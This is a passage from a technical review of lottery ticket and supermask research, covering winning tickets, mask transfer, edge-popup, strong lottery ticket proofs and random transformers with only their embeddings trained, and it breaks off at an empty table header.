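Evidence from language models is more limited, and much of it starts from weights that have already been trained. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers extended winning tickets to Transformers by resetting the weights to their values after several training steps. Maene and colleagues mention tickets that others found in BERT without rewinding. But BERT had already been pretrained on large amounts of text, and "no rewinding" meant resetting to those pretrained weights, so the result is little evidence about random ones.

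*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) also starts from pretrained models. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. It found that training a random subset of the weights was enough, as long as the subset was large enough. This suggests that many different subnetworks work after pretraining, so there is no need to search for a special one. In the small image networks, by contrast, random masks did worse than winning tickets. The result doesn't explain how pretraining produces a starting point from which so many subnetworks work.

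None of this work demonstrates a winning ticket at true random initialization in a large language model. The closest direct test is still Gale and colleagues' translation experiment, which failed. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that winning tickets exist broadly but have little practical use because they are so hard to identify before training. That may be right for small networks, but for larger ones the evidence better supports the claim that winning tickets exist at an early checkpoint.

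The lack of a positive result is only weak evidence that language models have no such tickets, because few people have much reason to look for them. The same 2025 paper quotes Frankle as saying that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area. The search also takes a lot of compute. Ma and colleagues count 11 rounds to delete about 90% of a network's weights at 20% per round, and for a language model each round would mean repeating the pretraining.

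## What a winning ticket's mask carries back from training

A winning ticket's starting values are random, but its mask comes from a trained network and can hold a lot of information. For the digit classifier, recording which 21% of its 266,000 weights to keep takes up to about 25 kilobytes. So when a ticket trains well from step zero, its starting values may have been lucky, or the mask may have contained enough information about the trained network that luck mattered less.

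### Masks chosen before training

If the random weights alone showed which ticket would win, it should be possible to find that ticket without training. Several methods try to do this by scoring each random weight. SNIP and GraSP use the weight's estimated effect on the loss or its gradients, and SynFlow uses how much signal passes through it. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested these three methods and a fourth that deletes the smallest starting weights. All four did better than random deletion but worse than pruning after training.

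They then shuffled each mask within its layers, which changes the weights it keeps but not the share kept in each layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, and drawing new starting weights did not reduce it either. The only useful information the methods had found was what share of the weights to keep in each layer.

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) went further and set each layer's share of weights by simple rules that ignore the data, then deleted weights at random within each layer. These "random tickets" matched or beat the existing methods that prune at initialization. However, subnetworks that kept partly trained weights passed the same checks, so their details did matter. Details also matter in ordinary magnitude pruning after training, where shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights hurts performance.

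A more recent search method can also find particular weights that matter. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) gives each weight a probability of being kept and optimises these probabilities. On ResNet-20, its masks did better than shuffled versions, versions with new starting weights, and versions that kept the lowest-rated weights. It kept a similar share of weights in each layer to other methods, so the advantage probably came from which weights it kept. The random-ticket results therefore apply to certain scoring methods and don't show that every mask reduces to a list of shares per layer.

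### Deleting a weight as a way of training it

A mask supplies the approximate final values of many weights. Pruning removes weights that ended training near zero, so setting them to zero puts them close to their trained values.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether setting deleted weights to zero matters by freezing them at their random starting values instead. The networks did significantly worse, except at high levels of pruning. The researchers then set a deleted weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. These networks did about as well as ordinary tickets when lightly pruned, and better when heavily pruned. Performance improved further when surviving weights that had moved towards zero also started at zero.

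A ticket at step zero has therefore already had some training, even though nobody has adjusted its surviving weights.

### Relearning the pruned solution

The rest of the ticket's training may largely repeat an earlier result. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared tickets with the pruned, fully trained networks that had produced their masks. They used a small digit-recognition network with 95% of its weights deleted, whose tickets started from initialization, and a ResNet-50 with 80% deleted, whose tickets started from step 2,000. For each, they trained five tickets and five networks with the same mask but fresh random weights. The table shows, in percent, each network's accuracy and how often its predictions differed from those of the pruned solution.

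| Network | Digits: accuracy | Digits: different predictions | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 98.5 | 0.9 | 75.7 | 9.4 |
| Same mask, fresh weights | 97.0 | 2.8 | 71.2 | 20.3 |
| Separately trained and pruned | 98.3 | 2.0 | 75.7 | 16.2 |

The separately pruned networks are the most useful comparison because they were about as accurate as the tickets. Their predictions differed from the pruned solution's about twice as often as the tickets' did, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why the tickets' predictions were so similar to that solution's.

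The tickets also ended closer to the pruned solution in weight space, at an average distance of 39 on ImageNet, compared with 216 for networks with fresh weights. Weights interpolated along the straight line from a trained ticket to the pruned solution stayed accurate, while the line from a network with fresh weights crossed a region of high loss. Averaging the predictions of five tickets added only 0.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 2.9 for fresh weights, as expected if all five tickets had learned nearly the same function.

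Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution, and that this success may be due more to pruning than to the starting weights. They also found that tickets don't begin with stronger gradients.

But the starting weights still contribute something, since the same mask with fresh weights did worse. The digit tickets also began closer to the pruned solution than fresh weights did, at a distance of 13.6 compared with 17.5, which is expected because the pruned solution came from training the tickets' starting weights.

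### A path back to a region of good solutions

A mask doesn't contain the trained values of the weights it keeps, so it isn't obvious how retraining reaches a good solution again. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) offered a geometric explanation in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space, and a mask restricts training to a flat slice of it. In a network with three weights, for example, deleting one leaves a plane. Most slices with very few dimensions contain no good solution near the one already found. The researchers proposed that a successful mask picks out a slice that does.

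Their evidence comes from comparing each round's trained network with the next round's, which has 20% fewer weights. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they rewound the surviving weights to step 0, 250 or 2,000. When rewound to step 0 or 250, the heavily pruned networks fell short of full accuracy, and error rose along the line between successive solutions. When rewound to step 2,000, they reached full accuracy and error stayed flat along that line. ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern, succeeding when rewound to step 5,000. However, error rose along the line between the first and last successful ResNet-50 networks, so many small changes can add up to a substantially different solution.

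The starting point also has to be robust, because deleting weights shifts it and training must still return to the same region. Paul and colleagues shifted the rewound weights by the same distance in random directions, and whenever pruning had succeeded, training returned to the same region after these shifts too. The mask thus ensures that a good solution is within reach, and a robust starting point lets training reach it.

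This also helps explain why pruning takes many rounds. Suppose that deleting weights moves the solution a distance *R*, and that the region of good solutions extends a distance *r*ᵢ in the *i*th of *D* directions. Treating the slice as random and the loss as a simple bowl, Paul and colleagues' formula implies that the fraction *f* deleted in one round must satisfy

*f* < (1/*D*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ² / (*R*² + *r*ᵢ²).

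Each term is close to 1 if the region is much wider than *R* in that direction, and close to 0 if it is much narrower. The limit predicted fairly well when random deletion would fail. Deleting the smallest weights worked slightly better than predicted because it tends to move the network in directions where the loss changes little. As pruning continues, the region narrows, so the network tolerates only smaller cuts.

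### Signs from the start and signs from training

Winning tickets in the small networks depend mostly on the signs of their starting weights. Zhou and colleagues tried giving every weight in a layer the same size, drawing new random values, and shuffling the old values. All three worked better when each weight kept its original sign. They suggest that training works from almost any starting values with the right signs but has trouble moving a weight across zero.

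In larger networks, the useful signs mostly come from training rather than from a lucky start. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, use a single neuron to show how this can happen. The neuron outputs *a* · max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) and has to learn max(0, *x*₁), so only the first input matters.

With only that input, the neuron learns the function if *a* and *w*₁ both start positive, which happens a quarter of the time. If *w*₁ starts negative, the neuron outputs zero whenever *x*₁ is positive, so it gets no gradient from the examples that matter most. Extra inputs can make it active on some of those examples, which lets training turn *w*₁ positive. Pruning then correctly removes the extra inputs, but resetting *w*₁ to its starting value makes it negative again, so the neuron fails even with a perfect mask. If training instead continues from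 the learned weights, the neuron succeeds whenever *a* starts positive, which happens half the time.

In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights deleted. They took masks from three pruning methods and combined them with different parts of the trained weights. With AC/DC, one of these methods, the pruned network reached 74.7% on ImageNet. Its mask and final signs, with random sizes, reached 74.9%. The mask and final sizes, with random signs, reached only 70.9%, hardly better than the 70.6% for the mask with entirely random weights. The final signs also recovered full accuracy with the other two methods.

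About half of the signs had flipped since initialization, as expected if the starting signs were random. Most of the useful signs had appeared by the tenth pass through the data, and signs from that point gave 74.0%. This fits the success of rewinding to an early checkpoint, which keeps the signs training has already corrected.

If trained signs are what matters, they should work with any random initial weights. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) transferred a mask and its trained signs to new random weights. This did not work well at first, which they traced to normalization layers, which rescale neurons' outputs. They changed the pruning procedure to make its result depend less on these layers' trained settings. A ResNet-50 with new random weights then reached 74.7% on ImageNet with 27% of its weights, compared with 75.3% for the full network. *The Early Phase of Neural Network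 Training* had found that signs alone were not enough, and Oh and colleagues attribute that result to the same layers.

In this experiment, training determines whether each weight starts negative, zero or positive, and the random initialization determines only the sizes. When a network succeeds this way, very little of its success comes from its own initialization.

### Moving a mask to another random start

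A mask without signs can also transfer to a new initialization if it accounts for which neuron does what. For example, suppose a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons has to learn max(0, *x*₁) + max(0, *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₃). Each neuron can handle one input, and because the network only adds the neurons' outputs, it doesn't matter which neuron handles which input.

Suppose training makes neurons 1, 2 and 3 in network A handle inputs 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and pruning keeps those three connections. Network B has different starting weights, and full training would make its neurons 1, 2 and 3 handle inputs 2, 3 and 1 respectively.

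| Neuron in B | Starting weights for inputs 1, 2, 3 | Kept by A's mask | Kept by the reordered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

With A's mask, B keeps three negative weights. None of its neurons responds to a positive input, so none can learn the function. To fix this, compare the two trained networks. A's neuron 2 and B's neuron 1 both respond to input 2, so give B's neuron 1 the row of the mask that belonged to A's neuron 2, and do the same for the others. B now keeps three positive weights and can learn the function. (The numbers exaggerate the problem, since an unmoved mask would usually keep some suitable weights by chance.)

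Adnan and colleagues did this for whole image networks, one layer at a time, pairing the neurons whose outputs were most strongly correlated across the training images. When they reordered a layer, they reordered the next layer's incoming connections to match. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights deleted, using weights from 25 passes into a 200-pass training run.

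| Width of the network | Original ticket | New start, same mask | New start, reordered mask | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 45% |
| 4 times | 95.6 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 50% |
| 8 times | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 71% |
| 16 times | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 85% |

The matching is approximate and works better in wider networks, which probably explains the trend. On ImageNet, where the matching was poorer, the reordered mask recovered only about a quarter of the loss for a ResNet-50 with the same share of weights deleted.

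Five standard-width networks trained with the reordered masks disagreed with each other on 10.7% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for five ordinary tickets, so the reordered masks did not simply reproduce the original solution. A useful mask doesn't have to lead training back to one particular function, although ordinary tickets usually do.

### How much luck remains

In the wider CIFAR-10 networks, fresh random weights seem to hurt mostly because the mask no longer matches the neurons' roles, and little because lucky initial values are lost. If a reordered mask works nearly as well on another initialization, the original one can't have been very special.

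The reordering adds some extra information, because Adnan and colleagues trained the second network before matching it, but much less than the mask does. For example, specifying an order for the digit classifier's 300 and 100 hidden neurons would take about 0.3 kilobytes, compared with up to 25 kilobytes for its mask.

The evidence is much thinner for weights that have had no training. When Adnan and colleagues trained the standard-width ResNet-20 from initialization, the original ticket was only one percentage point more accurate than the same mask on a new initialization, and reordering recovered about a tenth of that gap. They did not test the small digit classifier, where the case for lucky starting values is strongest. In that network, the original signs help and come from the random draw, so luck in the starting values may well still play some part.

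The random start seems to influence which neuron takes on which role. This gives particular neurons a head start, which can matter a great deal to a mask while making little difference to whether the full network learns the task. Bebchuk and Shavit accordingly describe a ticket in their toy networks as a mask together with its initial values. Each pattern in these networks depends on many weights, so deleting some of them changes patterns across a whole neuron. Whether the result is useful depends on the values that remain.

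## Accurate subnetworks inside untrained networks

Zhou and colleagues extended the idea of a winning ticket to networks whose weights are never trained. They coined the word *supermask* for a mask that deletes some of a network's random weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the resulting network classifies far better than chance.

The first supermasks came from trained networks. The masks that gave the nearly 40% accuracy mentioned earlier kept some weights that changed sign during training, so those weights had the wrong sign at the start. Masks that favoured large weights that had kept their original sign raised accuracy on digits to about 80%, but reached only about 24% on small colour photographs.

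They did much better by optimising the mask directly. They froze the random weights and gave each one an adjustable probability of being kept. At every step they drew a mask at random from these probabilities, measured the loss on labelled images, and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities. Multiplying the surviving weights in each layer by a common factor to make up for the deleted ones also helped. The table shows their best accuracies in percent.

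| Method | Digits | Photographs (Conv-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask from a trained network | 79.3 | 24.0 |
| Random weights, optimised mask | 95.3 | 65.3 |
| Random weights, optimised mask and rescaling | 97.8 | 76.3 |
| Trained weights | 97.7 | 78.3 |

### How edge-popup finds a subnetwork

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that random sampling was holding this method back. In a large network, the sampling will probably never produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients unstable. Their algorithm, edge-popup, doesn't sample:

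1. Give every connection a fixed random weight and an adjustable score.
2. In each layer, keep the connections with the highest scores (the top 30%, for example) and treat the others as zero.
3. Run a batch of labelled images through this subnetwork and compute the loss.
4. Update the scores of all the connections, including the deleted ones, without changing any weights.
5. Repeat from step 2. A deleted connection returns if its score rises far enough.

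Step 4 needs a trick, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup computes the gradient as if the score simply multiplied the connection's signal. Suppose a connection has weight *w* and score *s*, the neuron it comes from outputs *Z*, and the neuron it leads to receives a total input *I*. The update is

*s* ← *s* − α · (∂*L*/∂*I*) · *w* · *Z*,

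where α is a small constant. The product *wZ* is what the connection adds to the receiving neuron's input, or would add if it were kept. If *w* is 0.5 and *Z* is 2, the connection adds 1, so its score rises whenever a larger input would reduce the loss. With a weight of −0.5 its score would fall.

In the same network, ordinary gradient descent would change the weight by −η · (∂*L*/∂*I*) · *Z*. Apart from constant factors, the score changes by this amount times *w*. The score therefore rises when gradient descent would move the weight away from zero and falls when gradient descent would move it towards zero.

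Ramanujan and colleagues tested edge-popup on ImageNet with Wide ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with more channels per layer.

| Network | Method | Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Trained weights | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Mask on normally distributed random weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Mask on random signs, equal sizes | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
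| Wide ResNet-50 | Trained weights | 69 million | 78.1% |

The masked network matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network with about as many weights as the mask had kept. But it was almost five points less accurate than the same Wide ResNet-50 with trained weights. The match also required a random initialization in which all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude and only their signs are random.

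Having many possible masks seems to matter more than having many weights. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues also improved accuracy by widening the network without changing the number of weights the mask kept.

### Searches that choose how much to delete

Edge-popup requires choosing in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) tested different choices on a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, which classified small images of clothing. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on the shares chosen. Trying every combination of shares is impractical, since even a three-layer network with 950 weights has over 18 million.

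Their method, double-scoring, adds a dummy score for every real one. It ranks a layer's real and dummy scores together, keeps the top half, and then ignores the dummies. The more dummies in the top half, the more weights the layer loses, so the search can settle on any share of weights to keep without anyone choosing it. The dummies serve only to compete with the real scores for places in the top half. They receive no useful gradient, and freezing them at their random values changed accuracy only from 80.3% to 79.9%.

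To prune more heavily, Christopherson and colleagues also set a single overall target for the share of scores to discard. With a target of 90%, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup, but it had deleted only 81.3% of the weights, while edge-popup had deleted 90%. With a target of 95%, double-scoring did delete 90% of the weights, and its accuracy was 78.0%. At equal size, its subnetworks were therefore hardly better than those from a well-chosen edge-popup run, and its main advantage is reliability.

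Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the fixed share in another way. They multiply each frozen weight by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, add noise to the gates during the search, and penalise the expected number of open gates. At the end, they fully open or close every gate. A Wide ResNet-50 pruned this way reached 88% on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% of its random weights deleted. Swin-T, a transformer for images, reached 80% with half of its weights deleted, compared with 87.3% for a trained Swin-T.

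### Making a weight out of random numbers

Ramanujan and colleagues also gave a rough argument that good subnetworks should exist in any network that is wide enough. If each of *S* subnetworks has a tiny chance *q* of being good, the chance that none is good is about (1 − *q*)ˢ, which approaches zero as *S* grows. This is only an intuition, because subnetworks share weights and so their chances are not independent. The general claim, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without weight training, became known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis.

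Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. They start from a target, which is any network of a given size with bounded weights, and show that a larger random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The random network has two layers for every layer of the target. The extra layer creates many routes between any two neurons that the target connects directly, and the effective weight of a route is the product of the two weights along it. The mask keeps a route whose effective weight happens to be close to the target's weight. (It needs a pair of routes, one for positive signals and one for negative, because each neuron in between passes on only positive values.)

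Waiting for a single route to match is very inefficient. A random number between −1 and 1 has only a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of a given target. A match that close therefore takes about 100 draws, and one within 0.001 takes about 1,000. These requirements multiply across a whole network. For a target with two layers of 100 neurons, an error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, Malach and colleagues' bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons in each extra layer.

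Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this enormously by letting the mask keep several routes whose weights add up to the target. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random draws are

0.52, −0.31, 0.16, −0.68 and 0.90.

None of these is within 0.1 of the target, but the first three add up to exactly 0.37. The same draws can also approximate other targets. The first and third add up to 0.68, which is close to 0.7, and the third and fourth add up to −0.52, which is close to −0.5.

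Each draw can be included or left out, so *n* draws have 2ⁿ subsets. The range of the subset sums grows much more slowly than the number of subsets, so the gaps between neighbouring sums shrink roughly in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. Each additional draw therefore roughly halves the error, and getting within an error *e* takes on the order of log(1/*e*) draws. George Lueker proved a precise version of this in 1998, showing that with high probability the same set of draws works for every target in a fixed range.

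Pensia and colleagues used this to prove that a random network with twice the target's depth needs to be wider than the target only by a factor on the order of log(*dl*/*e*), where *d* is the target's width and *l* its number of layers. The theorem assumes that inputs have bounded size and that no layer of the target can make its input longer. With high probability, a single random network contains close approximations of all such targets.

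They also tried the construction on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights and an accuracy of 97.19%. They replaced each weight with the best subset of about 21 random numbers, and accuracy stayed the same. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found another logarithmic bound and removed some of Malach and colleagues' assumptions about the target. They draw the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero and build each target weight from progressively smaller pieces, much like a number in binary notation. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, proved a version for weights with a fixed number of digits, as in a real computer. In that setting, a subnetwork can reproduce the target exactly.

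### Attention heads

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended these proofs to the attention heads of transformers. To score how well two positions match, a head multiplies the numbers at one position by a "query" matrix and those at the other by a "key" matrix, then compares the results. A mask can only keep or delete each entry of a random matrix, so it generally can't turn that matrix into an arbitrary one. But the score depends only on the product of the query and key matrices. Each entry of that product is a sum of many terms, so the subset-sum idea applies without extra layers. The same argument works for the pair of matrices that determine what a head copies.

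The theorem requires the random head's internal dimensions to grow on the order of *d* log *d* for inputs of *d* numbers. The target's matrices must not lengthen their inputs, and the random query and key weights must start out larger than usual. To extend the result from attention heads to whole transformers, Otsuka and colleagues also had to leave out the normalization layers, which nearly all practical transformers have.

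In tests on a small synthetic task, the error halved with roughly every 12 dimensions added to the random head. Further experiments used edge-popup to find masks for untrained GPT-2 language models of three sizes. Starting with query and key weights about 2.8 times as large as usual, in line with the theorem, lowered the masked models' loss and brought it closer to that of trained models.

### Masking as a form of training

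Choosing the mask arguably creates a dog detector. This is the main objection to the view that a random network already contains the detector and that training only has to uncover it.

Zhou and colleagues described masking as training, and that description fits the later searches even better than the masks that prompted it. Edge-popup uses labelled images, a loss and gradients, and Ramanujan and colleagues ran it for 100 passes through the data, as many as they used to train ordinary networks. Recording which 30% of Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights to keep takes up to about 7.6 megabytes, so the resulting mask can hold a great deal of information. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone could rebuild a masked network from the mask and the seed of the random number generator. The seed contains no information about dogs, so anything in the network that is specific to dogs must come from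 the mask.

Pensia and colleagues' lower bound supports this. A linear function with *d* inputs and *d* outputs has *d*² weights, and specifying each to within an error *e* takes about log₂(1/*e*) bits. They proved that a random network needs at least on the order of *d*² log(1/*e*) weights before masks can produce every such function. Their proof counts the possible masks, since each distinguishable target needs a different one. The random network therefore has to be large enough for its mask to encode the target. The digit classifier experiment encoded its target in this way, by copying a trained network one weight at a time.

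*Slot Machines* (2021) makes selecting weights even harder to distinguish from training them. Its method stores several fixed random values for each connection and learns which one to use. Masking is similar, but the two options for each connection are a random value and zero. With enough options per connection, choosing among them amounts to setting the weight. On digit classification, the method reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

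Masking also changes what each neuron computes. For example, a neuron might add 0.6 times the amount of fur in a photograph to 0.9 times the number of wheels, so it responds more strongly to a car than to a dog. Deleting the wheel weight turns it into a fur detector that did not exist before.

Malach and colleagues proved that in networks with one hidden layer, masks that delete only whole neurons are about as powerful as keeping all the random neurons and training only the weights that combine their outputs. The neurons that survive such a mask compute what they did before, and combinations of random neurons can't efficiently approximate even a single neuron with chosen weights. Supermasks that delete individual weights can, because they change what the neurons compute.

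A thought experiment from an online discussion of the lottery ticket hypothesis gives an extreme example. In the imagined network, many parallel connections join each neuron to every neuron in the next layer, with weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, plus their negatives. A weight of 0.37 can be approximated by keeping only ¼, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128, which add up to about 0.367. A mask can cut any circuit of the right size out of this network. Yet before masking, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the network outputs zero for every input. It seems wrong to say that it contains a dog detector or anything else useful. Orseau and colleagues' proof works in much the same way, except that the pieces must come from random weights.

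If the objection is right, the neurons in a supermask's subnetwork may not respond to dogs at all in the full, unmasked network, so there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to strengthen that subnetwork.

### A looser standard than one working neuron

One reply in the same discussion is that the objection is too strict if it requires a single neuron that already detects dogs. Perhaps no single neuron does, but a weighted sum of neurons near the output does. Gradient descent could easily find that sum, and it would be reasonable to say that the detector was already there. Another argument in the reply is that every weight belongs to many subnetworks, some useful and some harmful. A weight's gradient roughly reflects how much it contributes to each kind, so a useful subnetwork could influence training even if it can't be detected in any single neuron.

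The first part seems right as a standard, and it matches the sense of being latent in the intact network, but supermasks aren't evidence that random networks meet it. Malach and colleagues' result on deleting whole neurons is about exactly these weighted sums, and it shows that they can do much less than a supermask can. One looser standard counts every function that small changes to all the weights could reach, which depends on how far training moves the weights.

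Edge-popup gives the second part some support. Its scores rise for the same weights that gradient descent would enlarge, so the gradients contain information about which connections a good subnetwork should keep. But edge-popup computes these gradients inside the current subnetwork, where most of the interfering connections are already gone, while ordinary training computes them with every connection active.

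### Whether ordinary training finds these subnetworks

In large image networks, ordinary training does more than select among the initial weights. Selection alone would keep some weights close to their starting values and shrink the rest towards zero. But in the sparse ResNet-50s discussed earlier, about half of the surviving weights had changed sign since initialization, which masking cannot cause.

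A trained network gives some indication of which untrained subnetworks are accurate. Christopherson and colleagues took masks that removed 90% of the weights, produced by repeated rounds of training and pruning, and applied them to the original random weights. The masked networks reached 64.2% accuracy on the clothing images, compared with 8.9% for random masks and 78.0% for double-scoring. Zhou and colleagues' masks from trained networks did well on digits, but on photographs they were far less accurate than optimised masks. Even the good results don't show that the subnetwork guided the training, because the training produced the mask.

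A subnetwork's accuracy before training doesn't seem to help it much after training. When Christopherson and colleagues trained the weights that double-scoring had kept, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.4%. Subnetworks chosen by the SNIP scoring method had fewer weights and started near chance, but they also trained to above 83%. So gradient descent could build an equally good classifier in a subnetwork that had no useful one at initialization.

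Finding the best subnetwork is also hard. Malach and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find it for all data, given standard assumptions about computational difficulty. A proof that a good subnetwork exists therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it. The result doesn't distinguish masking from training, because it was derived from the known difficulty of training small networks, and both methods usually work well enough in practice.

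A more direct test would be to find a supermask first, train the whole network from the same random weights, and then delete the supermask's connections. If training reinforced that subnetwork, this should reduce accuracy more than deleting the same number of similar connections elsewhere. One negative result would not rule out reinforcement, since a large random network has many good supermasks and training might have reinforced a different one. The theorems prove that accurate subnetworks are present at initialization and can be obtained by selecting connections, but ordinary training could still build its circuits another way.

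## Random transformers with only their embeddings trained

Supermasks change a random network by deleting connections. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) kept every connection and used gradient descent to train only the embeddings and the unembedding, with everything in between frozen at its random starting values. Most of their transformers had two layers. The token embedding gives each token a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and a second embedding adds numbers for the token's position. After the internal layers, the unembedding turns the final list into a score for each possible next token.

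A transformer with embeddings *E*, internal layers *F* and unembedding *U* computes *U*(*F*(*E*(*x*))) for an input *x*. Because *F* is frozen, training can only learn how to encode the input and how to read out the answer. If the trained network answers correctly, *F* must already turn the encoded inputs into states from which weighted sums can recover the answers. Zhong and Andreas infer that, given the right encoding, the frozen layers implement the task on some subspace of their possible inputs. This makes the function latent under selection, because gradient descent still has to find the encoding.

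### Four algorithmic tasks

The first task was addition modulo 199, where sums wrap around to 0 after 198. The second was retrieval, in which the network read up to 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers, and had to return the value paired with it. The other two tasks were adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced. The table shows median test accuracy, in percent, over ten random starts.

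| Task | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Bracket balancing | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

Zhong and Andreas attribute the 92.3% to poorly chosen training settings. The wide random transformers succeeded consistently across random initializations, so their success did not depend on a lucky one. The architecture seems to matter more, since a fully trained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, reached only 53.0% on decimal addition at the same width.

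The random transformers also resembled fully trained ones internally. In the retrieval task, a head in the first layer made each value attend to its marker, and a head in the second layer made the final marker attend to the matching value. Fully trained transformers use two similar steps in the copying circuit that Musat and colleagues studied, where the second head is called an induction head. In modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained transformers.

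### Subspace selection

An embedding can have the same effect as a mask without deleting any weights. The earlier neuron weighted fur by 0.6 and wheels by 0.9, and it became a fur detector when a mask deleted the second weight. Suppose instead that both weights are frozen and an embedding determines which pair of numbers the neuron receives. If each unit of fur enters as (3, −1), the weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. If each wheel enters as (3, −2), the sum is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. The neuron now responds to fur but not to wheels.

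Zhong and Andreas call the large-scale version of this *subspace selection*. Training the embeddings steers the network's activity into a few directions in which the frozen layers happen to do what the task requires. Each direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, so this differs from finding a sparse subnetwork, which would use only a few.

To check this, they measured how much of the variation in activity lay along the ten most variable directions and how much in the ten most variable neurons. After the first layer of the modular addition network, the ten directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation and the ten neurons for 3.3%. In the retrieval network, the figures were 30.0% and 1.8%. Fully trained networks also used few directions on these tasks, so this concentration isn't unique to random layers.

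The four tasks suit this method because none of them needs many dimensions. For example, brackets balance if the running total of opening brackets minus closing ones never goes below zero and ends at zero. One attention layer can compute the running total divided by the position, and a second can find its lowest value. That takes only a few numbers per token, however wide the network is. For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas give a construction that needs at most six.

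### Tasks that need more dimensions

The method did much worse at memorization. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, so there was no rule to learn. At a width of 128, a fully trained transformer memorized 80.5% of the pairs, while one with only its embeddings trained memorized 4.5%. Part of the difference is that the fully trained model had about 2.5 times as many trainable weights, but it also stored about seven times as much information in each of them (2.9 bits compared with 0.4).

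On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the random transformer reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and about 4 equally likely next tokens, respectively. The random transformer wrote largely grammatical sentences and kept to the topic, but its stories made little sense. With a width of 512 and about 10 million trained weights, it did only about as well as a fully trained transformer with a width of 32 and 0.7 million weights. Adding more random layers did not help.

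They tested the role of dimensions more directly with *circuit imitation*. They generated small random transformers as targets, each with three layers and a width between 4 and 128, then trained only the embeddings of another random transformer to reproduce a target's output probabilities. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, while fully trained transformers imitated the targets far better. In practice, then, there are limits to what a random transformer can do with new embeddings.

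### How much of the algorithm the embeddings supply

The trained parts contain between 90,000 and 627,000 weights, depending on the task. That is small compared with the frozen layers, which have about 25.2 million weights at width 1,024, but it may be enough to hold an algorithm. A fully trained transformer of width 16 balances brackets perfectly with about 8,000 weights in total.

Zhong and Andreas repeated the experiment with some of the embeddings frozen as well. The table gives median test accuracy in percent.

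| Task | Unembedding only | Token and position embeddings only | Token embeddings and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
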